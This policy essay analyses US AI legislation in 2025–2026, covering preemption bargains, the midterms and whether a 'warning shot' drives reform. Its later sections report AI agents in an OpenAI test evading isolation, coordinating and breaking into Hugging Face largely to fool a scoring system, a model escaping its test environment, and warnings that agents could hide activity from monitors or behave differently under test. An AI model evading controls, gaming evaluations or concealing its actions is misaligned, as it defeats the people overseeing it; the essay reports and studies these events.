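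However, although AI policy is a new subsystem, some of its participants' beliefs are older. People were arguing about superintelligence long before governments took an interest, and the most active participants brought those views with them. British coalitions on COVID-19 hardened within eight months, and AI coalitions have had four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. The midterm campaigns may have sped up the hardening by giving politicians a side to join.

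### Can learning keep pace with AI?

Forecasters have often been slow to adjust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected predictions of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still predicted too little progress.

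The joint statement has also dated quickly. It predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a committee of outside experts accepted an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, is well defined in four dimensions. The proof built on earlier human work, but it makes the shared forecast look too cautious.

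A delay in learning matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every six months, and opposing coalitions need two years to accept a finding about it. By then, the latest systems score 16 times higher than the ones the finding describes. If the measure doubles every three months instead, the gap is a factor of 256. These numbers are invented, but METR has found a similar change, with progress at Anthropic roughly doubling in speed.

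Faster progress could also speed up learning, because predictions come true or fail sooner. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory, and such demonstrations may come within months if the technology improves rapidly. The most persuasive demonstrations may be accidents, though, and any resulting policy change would not come from learning alone. It would be far better to find the same abilities in controlled tests before anyone is harmed.

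AI might also help with the analysis. An AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in July 2026, and the institute now uses several models to update its risk forecasts regularly. This removes some of the delay in producing estimates, but opponents will still take time to believe them, particularly when the models' makers have a stake in the answer.

Opponents could save more time by agreeing on the consequences of a test before anyone knows the result. They might agree, for example, that a developer must postpone a model's release if independent evaluators find that it can copy itself and resist shutdown, until the developer has fixed the problem. People who expect such a result soon would get a safeguard in time, at little loss to those who think it will never happen. The coalitions would still have to trust the evaluators, and a model that recognised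 the test could still pass by behaving differently. But the agreed policy could take effect within weeks of a result, without waiting years for either side to change its core beliefs.

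## Is there a hurting stalemate over American AI law?

Congress has been deadlocked over AI law since 2025, but neither AI companies nor safety advocates are yet suffering enough to need a deal. Each side can still hope to win something from state legislatures, the courts, the White House or the next election. The November 2026 midterms strengthened the safety advocates in Congress, but President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules and can still veto any bill.

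### The possible bargain

Many AI companies want one national rule in place of a growing number of state laws. Safety advocates want binding federal duties for developers of the most advanced models, and Congress has never enacted any. Congress could satisfy both groups by preempting some state laws and replacing them with federal duties.

What each side would gain depends on the form of preemption. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, distinguishes preemption, which replaces state laws with federal ones, from a moratorium, which pauses state authority and needs no federal standard. A moratorium would give the companies what they want from a deal and give the advocates nothing. Preemption can set either a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than federal law does, or a floor, which lets stricter state laws survive. With a floor, a company would know the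 national minimum but might still face extra duties in California or New York.

Deadlock probably hurts AI companies less than their complaints about a "patchwork" suggest. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more and more, six months after Trump had warned them not to. But the state laws on the most advanced models are fairly similar, because New York copied much of California's SB 53 and Illinois passed a law of the same kind. Mondaq's *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* describes SB 53 as a de facto standard-setter. A company that complies with California's law has therefore already done much of what New York and Illinois require. Deadlock hurts companies more by leaving them exposed to the risk that some state will pass a much stricter law.

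If the safety advocates are right about the danger, they lose more from delay. The state laws mostly leave companies to decide when a model is safe to release, and the models are improving quickly. Advocates who expect a catastrophe within a few years also have a weaker bargaining position, because they can't comfortably wait for better terms, while another year without federal rules might suit a company very well. Still, deadlock preserves the laws the advocates have won and their chance of winning stronger ones, and a bad federal deal could take away both.

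### Two failed attempts in 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Senators were less united than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with a Republican colleague collapsed. Almost nobody would defend this moratorium at the end, but many of the 99 were still open to some kind of preemption.

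Republican leaders soon tried again. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new preemption language, and they considered adding it to the annual defence bill. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* called this unlikely to work, partly because a deal acceptable to industry and the other interest groups might not be feasible. The leaders left preemption out of the defence bill in December.

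The companies' allies were also divided. In *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, Whittaker calls preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal split on technology, because Republican states have their own technology laws and their governors want to keep them. The deadlock is therefore partly a dispute about the power of the states, and a better safety provision might not win over a governor who objects to federal interference.

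### What negotiators offered in 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the first detailed bargain in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft published on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company would get around human oversight. Fines could reach $1 million a day, so a violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

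In exchange, the bill would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though not their use. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards.

Safety groups rejected the trade. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it for the same reason. Their position makes sense, because three states already required companies to publish safety plans. The draft offered safety groups national coverage and bigger fines, but it would have stopped states from going further while the technology changed quickly.

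The draft also lacked support from either party's leaders. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it the day it was released, and that the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, opposed the draft's preemption of state laws. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, supports preemption but said he would look to a different committee for AI legislation.

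Commerce Committee chair Cruz, majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a stronger bargain in September. Rozen reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that they were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test products. According to The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026), the government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

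This would have been a major policy change even by a strict standard. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

The talks lost momentum within three weeks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill could appear as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Semafor, 2026) described the concerns of Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee. By September 29 the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could now consider a bill only in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

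Cruz's interest in a duty of care did not extend to every safety proposal, since he blocked a separate bill on access to models before their release. Trump, meanwhile, preferred voluntary arrangements. He signed an executive order in June that set up voluntary government reviews of new models, and he reached a voluntary accord with AI executives. Such an accord gives advocates nothing they can enforce, and it lets the president argue that a law is unnecessary.

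Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic funds the campaign for stronger safeguards, so its failure to write a version those advocates would accept suggests that the two sides were still some way from agreement.

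After the midterms, the House plans moved towards the advocates' position. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan published a plan for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

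| Proposal | What would happen to state laws | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | A ten-year pause | Nothing new |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year preemption of laws on developing models | Publish and follow safety plans |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Preemption of laws on certain AI risks | Take reasonable care, submit to government tests and possibly accept a block on release |
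| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Preemption of some laws | Accept a block on release if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Trahan's plan, November 2026 | Stricter laws survive | Meet national standards on transparency, audits and incident reports |

The proposals have become more favorable to the safety advocates since 2025, but different people wrote them, so the shift is not a series of concessions by one side. The November plan also creates a new difficulty because its federal floor would leave stricter state laws in place, and companies would accept federal duties mainly to escape those laws.

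### Where each side can still win

Safety advocates can go to state legislatures, which don't have to wait for Congress. They need a majority and a willing governor in only one large state to impose duties on companies that operate nationally, and other states may then copy the law. State laws have so far been modest, partly because governors weakened them, but every new law adds to the pressure on the companies.

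The companies have had more help from the executive branch. On December 11, 2025, soon after Congress dropped preemption from the defence bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat state laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

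Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. His argument about the president is strong, because an executive order is not a statute and can't repeal a state law. A court could still find that a particular state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. While that remains uncertain, each side can be overconfident that it will win, which makes a settlement harder.

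Colorado shows that lawsuits can help weaken an AI law even without a ruling. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, since Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it and legislators had already delayed it. But AI companies got a weaker state law without accepting any federal duties.

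Elections give both sides another alternative to negotiating. The rival super PACs spent heavily in 2026 because a friendlier Congress could give either side more than a compromise in the current one. The side that loses an election can also usually try again in two years. In Oregon, by contrast, timber companies and conservation groups faced costly ballot measures that either could lose within months.

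### Scoring the dispute on the nine conditions

American AI law doesn't fully meet any of Sabatier and Weible's nine conditions for a negotiated agreement, although it partly meets five of them.

| Condition | Met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hurting stalemate | Partly | Congress has passed neither preemption nor federal duties, but companies can still release models and advocates keep their state laws |
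| Inclusion | No | Three senators led the September talks, while Cantwell and Trump both had objections and the House worked on separate bills |
| Neutral leadership | No | Party politicians run the talks, and no mediator has a comparable role |
| Consensus rule | Partly | The Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's veto make broad consent necessary, but neither coalition holds a veto of its own |
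| Mixed funding | Partly | The public pays for Congress, but rival AI interests finance its members' campaigns |
| Time and commitment | Partly | Obernolte and Trahan have worked on two bills together, but committee leaders will change in January |
| Partly empirical dispute | Partly | Tests can show what a model does, but not whether Washington or the states should regulate it |
| Trust | No | Advocates would depend on an administration that opposes mandatory rules to enforce them |
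| Poor alternative venues | No | State legislatures, courts, the White House and elections are all still open |

The scores are matters of judgment. For example, a reader could reasonably mark the consensus rule as met, because no ordinary bill can pass the Senate on one party's votes alone. But in Oregon's talks, timber companies and conservation groups each had a veto and a reason to use it sparingly. For federal AI law, senators and the president hold the vetoes, and they might be comfortable with the status quo even if both coalitions wanted to change it.

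Preemption is a dispute about which level of government should decide, and beliefs about that are usually policy core beliefs in the advocacy coalition framework. Studies could estimate how much it costs a company to follow several state laws, and evaluators can test a model for dangerous abilities. But evidence of high compliance costs won't do much to persuade someone who thinks states must be free to protect their residents.

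Trust is an even bigger problem, because the two parts of the bargain would take effect at different times. Preemption could stop states from enforcing their laws on the day the bill took effect, but federal duties would need standards, trained evaluators and an administration willing to act against large companies. The advocates would therefore make their concession first and wait for what they were promised, as Oregon's landowners did when they accepted stricter logging rules before getting a federal permit.

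The first and last conditions deserve the most weight. A respected mediator could help with several of the others, but could not stop the coalitions from turning to state legislatures or waiting for an election.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. The companies are therefore very unlikely to get preemption without federal duties, since there will be no Republican majority to add it to a budget or defence bill. They may face liability laws as well as safety rules, and their executives may have to testify before Congress. Representative Greg Casar has called for them to do so under oath (Rozen, 2026, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*).

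*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) puts the fall in technology shares in the days after the election at $2.5 trillion. Rozen attributes the fall partly to fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly to doubts about whether the industry's enormous spending would pay off, so the figure is not a measure of the election's effect.

Committee chairs friendly to the safety advocates can now write bills, hold hearings and demand documents. Trahan plans to require independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and to clarify that companies can be liable when their AI systems cause harm. But this stronger position gives the advocates less reason to accept a ceiling on state laws, and an offer they might have considered in September could look worse to them in January.

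A simple calculation shows how an election can first prevent a deal and then make one possible. Suppose that whoever controls Congress can secure 70 out of a prize of 100, leaving 30 for the other side. Before the vote, each side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, so each expects

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54.

The two demands add up to 108, and no deal can satisfy both unless each side would lose at least 4 by waiting. After the vote, the winner expects 70 and the loser 30. These add up to 100, so even a small loss from further delay leaves room for a deal.

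But the losing side in this case still has an ally in the White House. If the companies believe Trump's veto would get them 50 instead of 30, the two sides' demands add up to 120. They could then settle only if further delay would leave the two sides worse off by a combined 20. The midterms resolved who would control Congress, but it is still uncertain how long the president will resist.

The framework would count the midterms as an external shock because they transferred authority over AI law for reasons mostly unrelated to AI policy. Klaassen and colleagues note that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaigns. The AI super PACs tried to influence the result, so people inside the subsystem had some control over it, but they are very unlikely to have decided which party won the House and Senate. The shock was also partial, since the presidency, the agencies and most state governments did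 not change hands.

If Congress passes a major AI law in 2027, the law will therefore be hard to present as change without a shock. Even if two sides negotiate every line, one will be using power it gained in an election. A bill very close to the September proposal would be an exception, because Cruz and Thune were already discussing those terms under a Republican majority.

### The best case for a settlement in 2027

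Negotiators already know roughly what a deal would contain. In September, senior members of both parties were discussing a duty of care, government tests, a power to block dangerous models and limited preemption. Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. Klobuchar said she was still working towards an agreement. These statements are easy to make, but they matter because a deal will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

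The timing may also be favorable. The Carnegie Endowment found that major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan, and that the best time to pass one seems to be after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are entrenched. AI may be approaching that point. Leicht argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that supporters of AI legislation should prepare for the period just after the midterms, before the next primaries end the opportunity. In 2027 the parties will at least know who controls Congress for the next two years.

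Congress also rarely preempts a whole policy area, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and it doesn't need to settle the final division of power at once. It could choose something between a federal minimum and a federal maximum. For instance, it could set a single national format for safety plans and incident reports, which would save companies some work, and let states keep stricter rules on everything else. It could also make the deal conditional, as Oregon's forest accord did, so that the advocates wouldn't have to trust the administration as much. Preemption might begin only when federal evaluators were ready to test models, and lapse if Congress stopped funding the evaluators.

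Trump's opposition may not be decisive. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James whom Rozen interviewed, says Democrats could try to add AI rules to bills that must pass every year, and considers legislation much more likely than people think. Trump would have to veto an entire defence or spending bill to stop them. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly over a dispute about technology companies' legal liability, and Congress overrode him within days. Most voters in a Reuters poll published in October wanted new federal rules for AI, so some Republicans might be reluctant to defend a veto.

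### The best case against

A veto is still very hard to overcome. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republicans to oppose their own president on a subject he cares about. The override of 2021 was easier because both parties had supported the defence bill before he vetoed it. If AI rules divided the parties, a must-pass bill containing them could lose that bipartisan support, and leaders might drop the rules to save the rest of the bill, as Republicans dropped preemption in 2025. Mills's optimism also rests partly on the possibility of a crisis, which he thinks could build the support needed to overcome Trump's opposition.

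Trump also has little to lose from deadlock. In September he said existing authorities were adequate, and he can keep challenging state laws and making voluntary arrangements without Congress. He is in a similar position to the members of Congress who let the Klamath water agreement lapse.

The Democrats may be difficult partners as well. Their AI commission and Trahan disagreed in June about whether her draft was a basis for discussion, and winning the election has given each faction more reason to hold out for its own plan. Chuck Schumer, who expects to become Senate majority leader, has named consumers' electricity costs from data centres as a priority, so catastrophic risk will have to compete with that issue for time. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* argues that Democrats are unlikely to accept sweeping preemption without strong federal rules on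 privacy, civil rights and algorithms. Together, these demands would make the bill much more expensive for the companies.

The companies may see little to gain from a deal. A federal floor would still let California set stricter rules, and a ceiling that limited only state paperwork requirements might not be worth accepting a new federal power to block their models. They could reasonably decide to fight state bills one at a time and rely on Trump's veto until January 2029.

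This makes a settlement in 2027 possible but less likely than not. The stronger reason for doubt is that the companies and the advocates would each have to give up an alternative that is working for them. That could change if a large state passed a law with real power over releases, or if the courts struck down the existing state laws. But either event would hurt one side much more than the other, and the winning side would probably want better terms.

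## Is it better to wait for a warning shot?

Waiting for a warning shot looks like a poor strategy, because one has already happened and Congress has passed no law in response. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Investigations, bills and a lawsuit followed, but the incident seems to have drawn more attention to AI risk without changing many policymakers' minds.

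### Who wants to wait, and who doesn't

Some people think only a disaster will make governments act. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the head of one AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate (NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Russell did not name the executive, and himself urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk early.

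*Preparing for a warning shot* makes a milder claim, that pauses and mandatory oversight may become possible to discuss only after a concrete incident. *Warning shots*, an essay on how institutions react to shocks, cites Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Within a year Congress had passed a major education act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. But Sputnik made Americans want to develop technology faster. An AI shock could easily do the same, particularly if a rival country caused it.

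Other writers think reform should not depend on a shock. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which supports halting the development of more general AI, lists what must happen for a shock to lead to reform. The event must happen early enough to matter, and it must be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and want less AI as a result, and somebody must have a policy ready. A pandemic that someone created with AI's help could easily fail to meet these conditions. Scientists might never establish AI's role, just as they still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, and governments might respond by using more AI to develop treatments.

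*Warning shots: a theory* adds that comparisons with other technologies are misleading, because politicians could usually wait for the first disaster before acting on those, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone.

A third view is that a shock can help, but only if people have prepared for it. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest. Elmore concludes that campaigners have to explain the danger beforehand, which they should also do if no shock ever comes. She also finds it callous to hope for a shock.

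A reader's comment on her essay quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that people infer that an event was a warning shot rather than observe it directly. After a near miss, one person thinks "that was close" and another thinks the danger was exaggerated because nothing terrible happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and that the incident did not affect OpenAI's customers' data.

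Cotra, one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents had communicated and 700 of them had worked together on the attack. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool the scoring system, not to steal the test answers as she had assumed. The agents already had a way to get the answers.

In the advocacy coalition framework, the break-in was an internal shock because people in the subsystem could have prevented it. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

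The incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", met several of the conditions above. OpenAI had said that AI was responsible, so nobody could seriously deny it, and legislators already had relevant bills. But the incident was not very vivid, because it injured no one and disrupted few people's lives.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several similar incidents before July that policymakers had mostly ignored, including a largely automated attack on nine Mexican government agencies and an Anthropic model's escape from its test environment. The essay suggests that the July incident had more effect partly because the companies involved told people it mattered. If so, the public relies on companies to warn it, even though they have good reasons to keep quiet.

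### The response from July to December

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Within days, House members proposed a bill to let federal authorities halt AI models, and a bipartisan group of six proposed independent security audits (*White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news story reposted by Rep. Lieu's office). The following week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for the rapid release of the company's latest model (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026).

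On August 3, leaders of a House subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. In the *Oversight letter to OpenAI* (2026) from Rep. Casar's office, lawmakers asked the company to publish its logs and answer their questions by August 24. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework the White House showed companies in early August for overseeing the most powerful models included no process for reporting incidents to the public.

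In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) said the resignation was the main motive for the bipartisan Senate talks.

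That counts against the view that governments respond only to visible harm, because the resignation hurt nobody yet apparently did more to start those talks than the break-in had. However, Coxon resigned less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure, and senators might have paid less attention to the resignation without that disclosure.

Opponents of new rules then pushed back. On September 14 President Trump called the issue a "hoax", and the next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police" (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a "kill switch" that the companies, not the government, would control. He said passing a broader AI bill before the midterms would be impossible (Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026)). The Senate talks had stalled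 by the end of the month.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. The lawsuit could produce binding requirements, but only for OpenAI and only if the state wins or the company settles.

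By early December there were three serious federal bills on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, is a draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast a developer's models improve.

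The White House's SI Force, which deals with the developers of the most advanced models, also gave those developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The break-in may have contributed to this deadline and to the new bills, but the September warnings and the Democrats' victory in November may have contributed too.

### Did it change beliefs or only attention?

OpenAI's behaviour changed the most. It paused some of its training, moved staff to safety work and kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold. These steps were expensive, so they are better evidence of learning than a statement. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. Neither company had to change a policy core belief to take these steps, since both already accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous.

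In Congress, the incident mostly gave people a new argument for rules they already wanted. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who introduced the House kill-switch bill, had already proposed mandatory incident reporting in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Lori Trahan, who cited the break-in as a possible first in a series of escalating accidents, had published her first draft in early June. The letter from Republican attorneys general is not clear evidence that the incident won over opponents of new rules, who include many Republicans in Washington. It concerned one company's conduct, and the attorneys general could want an investigation without wanting a new regulator.

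Nobody seems to have surveyed legislators before and after the break-in, so some may have changed their minds without showing it. Surveying the sceptics from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment again would also be useful, because the July incident was a real example of agents evading controls, though not of an AI system copying itself or resisting shutdown.

### Why the shock wasn't enough

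In the framework, a shock has never been sufficient for major change. Somebody has to exploit it, and the dominant coalition can survive if its opponents don't gain enough power. In 2026 safety advocates were ready to exploit the break-in. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), for instance, used it on July 29 to ask for enforceable standards. The advocates had proposals and a sympathetic audience, but Republicans who opposed strong federal rules still led the House and held the White House. The November election transferred more authority over AI law than the break-in did.

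A dominant coalition can also absorb a shock by treating it as a fault that the existing arrangements can fix. OpenAI's new safeguards are valuable, but they also let a legislator conclude that the company has dealt with the problem. Kennedy's bill would have added a legal duty while leaving the company in control of the switch. And if policymakers see the incident mainly as a cybersecurity problem, the obvious response is to give defenders better AI.

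This is consistent with Pierce, Peterson and Hicks's review of the framework's applications, in which external shocks were as common where policy stayed the same as where it changed. But it is too early to say that the July break-in failed to change policy. Major legislation often takes more than five months, and the new Congress may yet use the incident to pass one of the December bills.

### How earlier learning can shape the response

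The history of international agreements supports preparing for a shock. Norman's *When have warning shots led to international...* compares several crises and finds that they led to agreements more readily when institutions and solutions already existed. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. When researchers discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, scientists already had an explanation, the United Nations had a forum for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

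In nuclear power, the response to a smaller accident helped after a larger one. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but American nuclear companies created an institute to inspect one another's plants. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, this institute became the model for a worldwide association. Governments also agreed on two binding conventions on nuclear accidents within five months, because the International Atomic Energy Agency could bring Cold War opponents together and draft the text. The 2011 accident at Fukushima received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

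Norman chose well-known cases and identified the helpful conditions in hindsight, so the cases offer guidance but do not test whether those conditions help. International agreements are also harder to reach than domestic laws. Three Mile Island led to major reforms of American nuclear regulation even though it harmed no other country.

In the framework's terms, learning before a shock can affect both how people interpret it and what they do next. If rival experts have already agreed on what an incident would show, either side will find it harder to dismiss. If they have also agreed on a remedy, a legislator can act before attention fades. AI policy was partly prepared in July. METR already had the expertise to investigate the agents' behaviour, and it published its findings with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, within weeks. But the coalitions had not agreed on what the government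 should do about such an incident.

### Could a prepared compromise lock in weak rules?

An agreement that opponents accept before a shock may be too weak to help after one. *Radical Optionality* describes how governments may lock in poorly designed rules if they act early or miss their chance if they act late.

The state laws on incident reporting support this objection. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators had copied this compromise from state to state. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and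 Llerena concluded that the laws arguably did not cover the break-in, the first major incident, and California officials later said it had not met their state's threshold.

The safety groups that rejected Trahan and Jay Obernolte's draft in June can also claim to have been partly right. If Congress had passed it, its preemption of state laws might have limited California's response to the break-in. The December bills would create stronger federal powers without that restriction on states. None of them has passed, so waiting has brought the groups only better proposals.

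A rough calculation shows how serious the lock-in problem would have to be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shock comes in time to be useful. Without preparation, it leads to a strong law 20% of the time, so waiting gives a total chance of

0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

With preparation, a shock leads to a strong law 50% of the time, and there is also a 10% chance of getting one without a shock. The total is then

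0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30%.

If an early compromise made legislators complacent, it would reduce the benefit of preparing. But waiting would be better only if complacency cut the chance of a strong law after a shock from 50% to below 10%. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks preparation helps less will worry more about lock-in.

The danger also depends on what the compromise contains. A law that leaves states free to go further, or that expires unless Congress renews it, is much easier to correct than a federal ceiling. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency the power to revise what companies must report, so that legislators don't have to predict every kind of incident. The coalitions could also agree now to require a prompt report and an outside investigation after any unauthorised break-in by a model under test.

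Another reason to settle these details early is that time may be short. Cotra warned in August that within six months, AI agents might be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that later agents might hide their activity too well for there to be another clear warning. Her forecast may be wrong, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it.
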